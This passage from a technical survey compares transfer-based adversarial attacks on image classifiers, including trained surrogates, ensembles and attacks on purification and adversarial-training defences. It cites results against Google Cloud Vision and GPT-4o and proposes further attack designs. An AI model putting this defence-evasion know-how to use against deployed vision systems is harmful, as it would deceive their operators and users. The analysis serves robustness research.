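A target can share the surrogate's architecture and still be hard to fool if it has a different training recipe, different training images, or a defence around it. The training recipe can matter more than the architecture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that adversarial examples can transfer poorly between two networks of the same architecture if only one is robust, and better between robust networks of different architectures.

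Most experiments mix differences in architecture with differences in training. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* points out that a ResNet-50 and a ViT trained on the same dataset usually differ in both. Its theory combines the two into a single "shift" between surrogate and target. Some of the poor transfer from CNNs to transformers may therefore be due to differences in training.

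### How the main defences work

Adversarial training changes the recipe. At each step it attacks the network being trained, then updates the weights to classify the attacked images correctly:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The network learns to ignore faint patterns that a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can erase. It usually also becomes less accurate on clean images.

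Randomised smoothing surrounds a classifier $f$ with noise. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image and returns the label that $f$ gives most often. If the winning label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no perturbation with a total (Euclidean) size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, this radius is 1.16. A perturbation of 16/255 in every value of a 224 × 224 image has a Euclidean size of 24.3, so the guarantee says nothing about the attacks in this field.

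Diffusion purification, whose best-known version is DiffPure, cleans an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. It adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and restore a natural-looking image. Coarse perturbations survive this better than fine ones. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the attack changes each pixel by 0.1, the noise hides a change whose sign varies from pixel to pixel. But if the sign is the same across a block of 100 pixels, the block's average shifts by 0.1, while the noise in that average has a standard deviation of only 0.05.

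### DRA on ResNet-50s with other training recipes

Zhu and colleagues tested DRA on several ResNet-50s that differed from the surrogate's starting network only in their training. One was trained on Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the textures in each ImageNet photograph with those of a painting. Another was trained with AugMix augmentation, and others were adversarially trained with very small perturbations. The attacks used a ResNet-50 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The last two columns give targeted success rates.

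| Training of the target ResNet-50 | PGD | MI-FGSM | SGM | DRA | TTP, targeted | DRA, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized ImageNet only | 34.4 | 57.0 | 49.7 | 98.1 | 57.8 | 88.6 |
| AugMix | 39.6 | 64.3 | 72.6 | 98.3 | 88.8 | 92.2 |
| Adversarial, 0.5/255 | 3.6 | 27.5 | 9.3 | 88.9 | 14.2 | 67.0 |
| Adversarial, 1/255 | 2.9 | 17.9 | 5.4 | 63.2 | 1.2 | 24.2 |

On the most robust target, Zhu and colleagues report a 63.2% success rate for DRA and 5.4% for SGM. MI-FGSM is a better baseline at 17.9%, but DRA still succeeds more than three times as often. Errors on clean images can explain very little of DRA's success, because plain PGD scores only 2.9% on the same network. Such errors are an even weaker explanation for the targeted result, since a network that was only making mistakes would rarely predict the attacker's label.

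However, these networks are only weakly defended. The attack's perturbations can be 16 times as large as the largest used to train the last target. DRA's success rate fell by 26 points when that training perturbation rose from 0.5/255 to 1/255, so a network trained to resist perturbations of 4/255 could well be much harder to fool.

The choice of surrogate also matters more here than on ordinary targets. DRA's four main surrogates do almost equally well on ordinary CNNs, but on the last target their success rates range from 33.1% for DenseNet-201 to 66.6% for DenseNet-121. The baselines from ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201 look unreliable, because PGD, MI-FGSM and an attack that blurs the gradient give nearly identical results from each surrogate, although MI-FGSM was clearly better than PGD from both in the main experiment.

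### How many of the successes are clean errors?

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes a model adversarially trained with a fast method by Wong, Rice and Kolter. Plain MI-FGSM scores 40.6% on it and MTA 40.4%, a difference of two images in 1,000. But the benchmark counts every wrong answer as a successful attack, and its tables don't give the model's error rate on unattacked images.

That error rate is probably high. I-FGSM scores 39.7% on this model but only 7.5% on an undefended ViT, and adversarial training is unlikely to have made a network five times easier to fool. Strong and weak attacks also score almost the same on this model. SGM's success rate is twice I-FGSM's on VGG-16 (73.2% against 36.5%), but only 1.6 points higher on the adversarially trained model.

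The lowest score for any untargeted attack on this model is 38.4%. The model's clean error rate can't be higher than that unless the attack corrected some of its mistakes, and the narrow range of scores suggests that it isn't much lower. Earlier results in *TransferAttack*, the code library that Xiaosen Wang, Zeyuan Yin and colleagues built for the benchmark, show the same pattern with a ResNet-18 surrogate. I-FGSM scored 30.3% and MTA 30.4% on an adversarially trained model, while I-FGSM fooled a ViT only 4.9% of the time. The library's test images were supposed to be ones the models classified correctly, but that selection may not have covered the defended models.

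If the clean error rate is 38.4%, an attack with a reported score of $s$ fools $(s - 38.4)/61.6$ of the images that the model would otherwise get right:

| Attack | Reported score (%) | Estimated share of correct images fooled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MTA | 40.4 | 3 |
| MI-FGSM, ordinary ResNet-50 | 40.6 | 4 |
| Model Alignment | 44.1 | 9 |
| LGV | 44.6 | 10 |
| DSM | 45.0 | 11 |
| AGS | 45.3 | 11 |
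| "More Bayesian" surrogate | 48.6 | 17 |
| PGN, ordinary ResNet-50 | 49.0 | 17 |
| AWT | 50.5 | 20 |
| OPS, ordinary ResNet-50 | 60.9 | 37 |
| DRA | 70.8 | 53 |

The shares depend on the assumed error rate. If that rate were 30%, MI-FGSM would fool the target on 15% of the images it otherwise classifies correctly, and DRA on 58%. DRA's advantage would shrink from roughly fifteenfold to fourfold.

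By either estimate, most of the trained surrogates gain little on this target. AWT does better, but it scores only 1.5 points more than PGN, which uses no weight tuning. DRA, which runs an ordinary attack on a trained surrogate, has the highest score of any attack in the benchmark. It beats every attack on an untrained surrogate, including OPS, which did much better than DRA on undefended transformers.

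Why DRA does so well is unclear. Its fine-tuning may make the surrogate resemble an adversarially trained network, and Awad and colleagues found that such networks are much better surrogates for robust targets than ordinary networks. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues include an adversarially trained surrogate in their tests on defended targets, so their results can't show whether DRA has any advantage over adversarial training here.

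### Smoothing, denoising and purification

The benchmark's other four defences are randomised smoothing, DiffPure, and two networks called HGD and NRP that learn to remove perturbations before classification. These are the success rates at 16/255:

| Success rate (%) | Smoothing | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, ordinary ResNet-50 | 27.4 | 17.9 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| MTA | 26.4 | 48.9 | 55.9 | 14.5 |
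| LGV | 32.7 | 58.2 | 67.2 | 18.0 |
| DSM | 33.7 | 58.6 | 71.6 | 20.4 |
| Model Alignment | 34.3 | 80.9 | 72.7 | 23.0 |
| "More Bayesian" surrogate | 36.7 | 90.8 | 82.3 | 24.8 |
| AGS | 34.0 | 67.1 | 56.7 | 38.0 |
| PGN, ordinary ResNet-50 | 42.3 | 75.2 | 78.0 | 44.5 |
| AWT | 44.9 | 77.4 | 80.5 | 49.2 |
| DRA | 85.7 | 93.2 | 86.4 | 75.3 |
| OPS, ordinary ResNet-50 | 69.4 | 98.1 | 92.5 | 88.9 |

Among the defences, HGD shows the largest gains for the trained surrogates. Model Alignment gains 63 points over MI-FGSM on it, but only 10 under DiffPure and 7 under smoothing. MTA gains 31 points on HGD and almost nothing on any other defence. HGD behaves much like another undefended CNN. Model Alignment, for example, reaches 80.9% on HGD and 83.5% on Inception-v3. Once a perturbation gets past the denoiser, the classifier behind it probably has weaknesses similar to those of an undefended CNN.

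The weakest attacks all score about 26% against smoothing, so these scores also seem to include many errors on clean images. MTA's 26.4% may therefore contain hardly any real successes. DRA scores far above 26%, at 85.7%, and OPS is second best, 16 points behind.

Under DiffPure, DRA raises success from 13.3% to 75.3%, the largest gain of any trained surrogate. The attacker needs only the fine-tuned ResNet-50, not a purifier. But OPS reaches 88.9% from an ordinary ResNet-50, so an attacker doesn't need a specially trained surrogate to succeed against DiffPure. PGN, which doesn't tune weights, is less than five points behind AWT, so most of AWT's gain again doesn't come from weight tuning.

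Coarser perturbations may explain part of DRA's success against purification. TIM, an attack that blurs the gradient of an ordinary surrogate before each step, succeeds 32.3% of the time under DiffPure. This is 19 points more than MI-FGSM, although the two attacks have the same success rate on VGG-16. Zhu and colleagues show examples in which DRA's perturbations follow the pictured object's features, while PGD's look irregular. A purifier would be less likely to remove perturbations that follow those features.

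Another possible reason comes from the data-distribution hypothesis. DiffPure makes an image more typical of photographs in general, without using information about its class. DRA is designed to make the image less typical of its own class. If the result still looks like a plausible photograph of something, nothing in the purification pushes it back toward its original class. Comparing the frequencies of the perturbations before and after purification would help distinguish this explanation from the perturbations simply being coarse.

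### Stricter tests

All of these untargeted results use a budget of 16/255, the protocol that *Shared Vulnerabilities* criticises for overstating transfer. It proposes four controls:

- Run untargeted attacks at 4/255, so that general damage to the image is less likely to cause the errors.
- Run targeted attacks at 16/255.
- Attack a robust network from an ordinary one of the same architecture, and vice versa.
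- Count only images that every system in the comparison classifies correctly without an attack.

DRA's results on adversarially trained ResNet-50s come closest to meeting these conditions. The surrogate is fine-tuned from an ordinary network, the robust targets share its architecture, and the tests include targeted attacks. The targeted success rate on the network trained at 1/255 is 24.2%, which is a more cautious measure of DRA's strength than the untargeted rate of 63.2%.

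Wang and colleagues also ran targeted attacks on their five defended models, with 300 steps at 16/255. DRA is not among the attacks, but two other trained surrogates are:

| Targeted success rate (%) | VGG-16 | HGD | Adversarially trained | Smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASD-WS | 82.2 | 76.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| "More Bayesian" surrogate | 85.3 | 56.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
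| OPS, ordinary ResNet-50 | 19.7 | 70.0 | 45.2 | 36.3 | 48.8 | 39.1 |

In targeted attacks, both trained surrogates do well on VGG-16 and HGD but fail almost completely on the other four defences. This makes the "more Bayesian" surrogate's untargeted scores, such as 48.6% on the adversarially trained model, look much less impressive. At the same budget, OPS makes each defended model return the chosen label at least 36% of the time, so the failure isn't inevitable. A targeted test of DRA on these models would be very informative, since its untargeted scores are much higher than the other trained surrogates'.

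An attacker who knows what kind of defence to expect can also put a similar defence in the surrogate. *Shared Vulnerabilities* tests this with PGDTransfer, a form of PGD that attacks a public diffusion purifier and the classifier behind it. The purifier is random, so the attack averages the loss over several runs before each step. With perturbations of only 4/255, its examples succeeded against other purifiers 80.4% of the time on average. These targets included simple filters and image compression as well as diffusion models.

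That figure isn't comparable with DRA's 75.3%, because the surrogate and target systems in the PGDTransfer experiment share a classifier and differ only in their purifier. DRA has to transfer to a new classifier too. Examples made with a weak purifier transferred poorly to stronger diffusion-based ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities* doesn't test whether examples made against one family of defences, such as adversarial training, also work against another, such as purification. An obvious next step would be to place a public purifier in front of a DRA surrogate, attack both together, and test the examples on a target with a different classifier.

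Ordinary targets are changing too. Wang and colleagues note that the newer ResNet weights in torchvision, a widely used model library, were trained with stronger augmentation and are more robust than the old ones, and they recommend using the new weights for evaluation. Success rates measured on the old weights may therefore overstate how well an attack would work on the same ResNet with the newer weights.

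### Targets trained on different data

DRA includes the most direct test of a change in the target's training data. It fooled a network trained only on Stylized ImageNet 98.1% of the time. Stylized ImageNet has the same objects and labels as the original photographs, so the two differ mainly in texture. A second network, trained on both the stylised and the original images, is a weaker test because plain PGD already fools it 84.3% of the time. DRA's ImageNet-V2 experiment changed only the images under attack, so it doesn't test a change in training data.

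The 2022 attack on Google Cloud Vision, an image-labelling service, is more realistic. Zhu and colleagues used a ResNet-50 surrogate to alter 500 images that the service had labelled correctly. The service returns a list of labels instead of a single class, so an untargeted attack counted as successful if the true class was missing from the list, and a targeted attack if the chosen class appeared in it.

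| Attack on Google's service | Untargeted success (%) | Targeted success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 50.6 | 8.2 |
| Simple | 51.8 | 19.4 |
| DRA | 86.6 | 48.6 |

The untargeted gain of 36 points over PGD is large, but the baseline is suspiciously high, since PGD from the same surrogate fools Inception-V3 only 20.9% of the time. Noise alone may push the true label off the service's list, and a control with random noise of the same size would have helped test this. The targeted result is better evidence, even though the target label counts at any position on the list. It shows that DRA can give an image enough recognisable features of a chosen class to affect a commercial system whose training data is unknown. The comparison omits MI-FGSM and random resizing, and Google may have changed the service since.

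AGS and PGA use surrogates trained on images unlike the target's, such as flowers in PGA's case. DSM's face-verification test probably also involved a difference in training data, because its four targets were public systems with their own training histories, but the test didn't isolate the effect of that difference.

The main experiments on MTA, Model Alignment, LGV, the "more Bayesian" surrogate and AWT use targets that classify the same dataset as the surrogate, so they don't show how much of each gain depends on shared training images. A researcher could measure this by splitting ImageNet's training photographs into two halves, training one set of targets on each, and making every surrogate from the first half only. The two sets of targets would have the same architectures, labels and training recipes, so any difference in transfer between them would come from the photographs.

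## What does a trained surrogate cost, and would an ensemble do as well?

Most methods for training a surrogate need the target's training images, or a close substitute, and hours or days of computation. An attacker could instead download several ordinary classifiers and attack them all at once, which is called an ensemble attack. Whether training a surrogate is worthwhile depends on how the two approaches compare in data, computation and success rate.

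### What each method demands

| Method | Training images | Labels for them | Other models | One-off training | Extra work in each attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRA | ImageNet | Yes | None | 20 epochs | None |
| LGV | ImageNet | Yes | None | 10 epochs | None, but 40 saved sets of weights |
| Model Alignment | ImageNet | No | One or more | 1 epoch | None |
| Adversarial Weight Tuning (AWT) | None | – | None | None | Two weight updates' worth of gradients per step |
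| Ordinary ensemble | None | – | Several | None | One gradient per model per step |

Running DRA on a ResNet-50 took Zhu and colleagues 160 hours on one V100 GPU, with 20 epochs of eight hours each. Ma and colleagues don't give a time for Model Alignment, but finding a good surrogate took up to three epochs, with three learning rates to try. An attacker could usually download the reference model instead of training it.

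Chen and colleagues object in the AWT paper that fine-tuning methods assume access to suitable data and take a long time on large datasets. AWT avoids both problems but needs more computation for each attack. At each of its ten steps, it computes two gradients at each of 20 points around the image, or 400 in total. Tuning the weights requires two more gradients per step for both the clean and the adversarial image, which adds 40, or about a tenth. However, every image needs its own version of the weights, so the attacker can't run a batch of images through one shared network, which is the usual way to use a GPU efficiently.

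### Spreading the cost over many images

DRA's 160 hours come to 9.6 minutes per image if the attacker makes 1,000 adversarial examples, and 5.8 seconds if they make 100,000. Model Alignment needs no second derivatives, so its single epoch should take well under eight hours on the same GPU. Even eight hours would come to only 29 seconds per image for 1,000 images and 0.3 seconds for 100,000.

Training times from different papers are hard to compare because the hardware differs, so the table below uses a rough count of gradient computations instead. It counts one computation per epoch for each of ImageNet's training images, of which there are about 1.28 million. This underestimates the computation needed for DRA, whose loss contains second derivatives, and for Model Alignment, which also has to run the reference model.

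| Gradient computations per attacked image | 1,000 images | 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| DRA, training | 25,600 | 256 |
| LGV, training | 12,800 | 128 |
| Model Alignment, training | 1,280 | 13 |
| AWT, whole attack | 440 | 440 |
| Ten-step PGD on one network | 10 | 10 |

By this count, DRA followed by PGD takes less total compute than AWT only after about 60,000 images, and probably much later because DRA uses second derivatives. Anyone who can download fine-tuned weights avoids the training compute.

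By the same figures, the computation in one epoch of alignment is enough to run 128 extra ResNet-50s instead at every step of a ten-step attack on 1,000 images. For 100,000 images, it is enough for only one. A comparison between an aligned surrogate and a two-model ensemble is therefore roughly fair for a very large attack, but it greatly favours the aligned surrogate for a small one.

### Attacking the surrogate and the reference model together

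Model Alignment needs two networks, so its natural rival is a direct attack on their averaged logits. Ma and colleagues compared the two approaches using PGD, with ResNet-18 as the reference model:

| Success rate (%) | VGG19 | Inception-v3 | Swin | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 64.9 | 49.6 | 29.0 | 22.6 |
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 together | 75.9 | 60.1 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| One aligned ResNet-50 | 90.6 | 71.4 | 49.1 | 25.5 |
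| Two ResNet-50s and two ResNet-18s | 93.0 | 78.6 | 41.8 | 12.3 |
| Two aligned ResNet-50s | 96.1 | 84.7 | 57.3 | 15.4 |

They don't state the perturbation budget for this test. It was probably 8/255 with 40 steps, as in the experiments just before. It can't have been their usual 4/255, because the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled VGG19 only 43.5% of the time at that budget.

The aligned ResNet-50 beats the two-model ensemble on all ten targets, and two aligned networks beat the four-model ensemble on all ten. The aligned surrogates also need fewer gradients per step. For CNNs, these results are good evidence that aligning a surrogate to a reference model provides a transfer benefit that attacking the reference model directly does not.

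The transformer results are harder to believe. The two-model ensemble does worse than either member alone on all four transformers, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of transfer between architectures. That difficulty would explain a small gain, but not a loss. The test images depended on the surrogate and the target, so the rows may not cover the same images. In a later experiment with a budget of 16/255, *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite, with success on ViT-B rising from 46.4% to 51.2% when the attack used four ResNets instead of three.

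### Using many ordinary models at low cost

Two or four models make a small ensemble by current standards. An attacker can download 20 ImageNet classifiers, but running all of them at every step takes five times as much computation as running four. Yang and colleagues avoid the extra computation with their Selective Ensemble Attack (SEA), which draws a new random set of models at each step. With four of 20 models per step and ten steps, an attack uses about 18 different models on average but never runs more than four at any step.

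They tested SEA with MI-FGSM at 16/255 on two CNNs, two transformers and four defended models:

| Ensemble | Average success (%) | ViT-B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The same four models at every step | 72.6 | 54.7 |
| Four of 20 models, redrawn at every step (SEA) | 88.4 | 77.3 |
| All 20 models at every step | 93.2 | 85.5 |

SEA recovers about three-quarters of the full ensemble's benefit with a fifth of the computing resources. SEA took 5.9 minutes and 14.1 GB of GPU memory to make 1,000 adversarial examples. With only two models per step, so that each of the 20 contributes exactly once, the average was still 85.5%. The gain is smaller when the attack is already strong. With PGN, the attack that searches for flat peaks, SEA raised the average only from 92.9% to 95.9%.

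DRA appears to need far more computation than SEA for similar success rates. On ViT, Swin and HGD, SEA with MI-FGSM scored 77.3%, 78.6% and 96.5%. DRA scored 75.3%, 86.4% and 93.2% in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which used the same budget and number of steps. The comparison is rough because the target weights may differ and Yang and colleagues used only images that every model classified correctly. SEA took six minutes of computation, while DRA took 160 hours before the attack could begin. If the GPUs were equally fast, DRA's training would take less time per image than SEA's attack only after about 1.6 million images.

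Yang and colleagues deliberately left out methods that modify the surrogate, so they have no results for SEA with trained surrogates.

### Scaling laws for the number of surrogates

How far can an attacker go by adding ordinary models? Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, ran targeted attacks with between one and 64 pretrained classifiers. They used 100 images, five target labels, a budget of 8/255 and 40 steps. The targets were Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt models, none of which belonged to the ensemble. The success rate fitted a simple formula in the number of models $T$:

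$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C.$$

The slope $\alpha$ depended on the target's architecture, while $C$ also varied with the attack's settings and the target label. Under the formula, each doubling of the ensemble adds the same number of percentage points. If going from one model to 64 adds 30 points, each of the six doublings adds five, so the second model alone adds as much as the last 32 combined. The formula must eventually fail, since a success rate can't exceed 100%. In the SEA experiments, the gains had already slowed after 20 models.

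Liu and colleagues also prove that the attack's average loss over all possible models approaches its best value at a rate of $1/T$. The proof assumes that the surrogates are independent draws from the same distribution as the targets. They acknowledge that this assumption doesn't hold for public ImageNet models and that the theorem doesn't directly explain their measurements.

Large ensembles of ordinary models also worked against defences. For targeted attacks, Liu and colleagues report improvements of more than 70% on HGD, 30% on DiffPure and 20% on adversarially trained models. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, targeted attacks from the two trained surrogates almost never succeeded against DiffPure or the adversarially trained model, even at twice the budget. The two studies used different target labels and defended models, but the contrast is large. With an ensemble of CLIP image encoders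 instead of classifiers, Liu and colleagues reached success rates above 90% on GPT-4o, a commercial model that describes images in words. None of the trained surrogates has a comparable result.

### Why more models help, and why the gains shrink

The gradients of ordinary networks are almost at right angles to one another. Liu and colleagues found that the average gradient therefore shrinks as the ensemble grows, and that MI-FGSM eventually stalled with many models. They instead used an attack that favours directions on which the models agree. Yang and colleagues did not have this problem using MI-FGSM with 20 models, though their attacks were untargeted and had twice the budget. A small average gradient does not necessarily weaken the attack, because the attack uses only the gradient's signs.

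A small calculation shows what averaging does to the direction. Suppose each surrogate's gradient has length 1, a cosine of $s$ with the target's gradient, and a cosine of $r$ with every other surrogate's. The cosine between the average of $T$ surrogate gradients and the target's gradient is then

$$\frac{s\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{1+(T-1)r}},$$

which can never exceed $s/\sqrt{r}$. Averaging cancels what is peculiar to each network, but not what the surrogates have in common.

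If $s$ and $r$ were both 0.043, the cosine between Ma and colleagues' ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 before alignment, the ensemble's cosine with the target would be 0.096 with six models, 0.143 with 20 and 0.179 with 64, and would approach 0.207 as more were added. One epoch of alignment raised the ResNet-50's cosine with the ResNet-18 to 0.096, so it improved the first attack step about as much as adding five ordinary networks would. The equivalent number of added networks is probably smaller for an unseen target, because the ResNet-50 was trained to match this ResNet-18.

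### Do ensembles of trained surrogates keep improving?

Training a surrogate may raise $s$, but it can also raise $r$. Different DRA surrogates produce noticeably correlated perturbations, so an ensemble of them may stop improving early. If $r$ were 0.25, an ensemble of any size could at most double the cosine of a single surrogate. Nobody has tested this prediction. Ma and colleagues found that attacking two aligned ResNet-50s at once instead of one raised transfer to Inception-v3 from 71.4% to 84.7%, but they didn't test more than two.

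*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* goes much further with a method called DRAP. It fine-tunes five networks for 40 epochs each at a high learning rate and saves the weights after every epoch, much as LGV does. The five are a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt, a ViT-B and two adversarially trained networks. The attack takes 200 steps, each on a different one of the 200 saved sets of weights. It also looks for flat regions around the image. The rival attacks use the five original networks together. With an untargeted budget of 4/255, the average success rates over 31 targets were:

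| Success rate (%) | Ordinary CNNs | Ordinary transformer-type networks | Adversarially trained CNNs | Adversarially trained transformers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, five original networks | 40.4 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 11.9 | 22.2 |
| MI-FGSM, five original networks | 55.1 | 23.2 | 16.6 | 13.3 | 30.1 |
| SIA, five original networks | 82.9 | 49.2 | 17.5 | 12.8 | 45.1 |
| DRAP without the search for flatness | 77.7 | 36.3 | 24.1 | 20.0 | 43.6 |
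| DRAP | 80.3 | 42.6 | 24.9 | 20.2 | 46.2 |

Without the search for flatness, DRAP needs only one gradient per step, or 200 in total. I-FGSM on the five original networks computes 1,000 gradients and succeeds half as often. Part of that difference comes from momentum, which DRAP uses and I-FGSM does not, but MI-FGSM, which also uses momentum, is still 13.5 points behind DRAP. So saved weights from fine-tuning can make a much better ensemble than the networks they came from.

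A stronger attack again removes much of the advantage. SIA, which transforms different regions of the image in different ways, beats DRAP on ordinary targets without any fine-tuning. Adding momentum raises SIA's overall average to 47.7%, and combining both with DRAP raises it to 51.1%. The 3.4-point gain from DRAP comes from adversarially trained targets and ordinary CNNs, and ordinary transformers show no gain.

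This comparison leaves out the 200 epochs of fine-tuning. Spread over 1,000 test images, they add at least 256,000 gradient computations per image, while the attack itself takes about 1,000. None of these papers compares a trained surrogate with an ordinary ensemble given the same total computation, including training. For a few thousand ImageNet images, the ordinary ensemble would probably do better, because the attacker would have far more computation than needed to use every good public model.

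The case for an ensemble depends on ImageNet having dozens of public classifiers. For a narrower task, such as recognising car models or faces, an attacker may find only one or two networks to download. Model Alignment or DRA could then be worth the extra training, if the attacker also has suitable training images.
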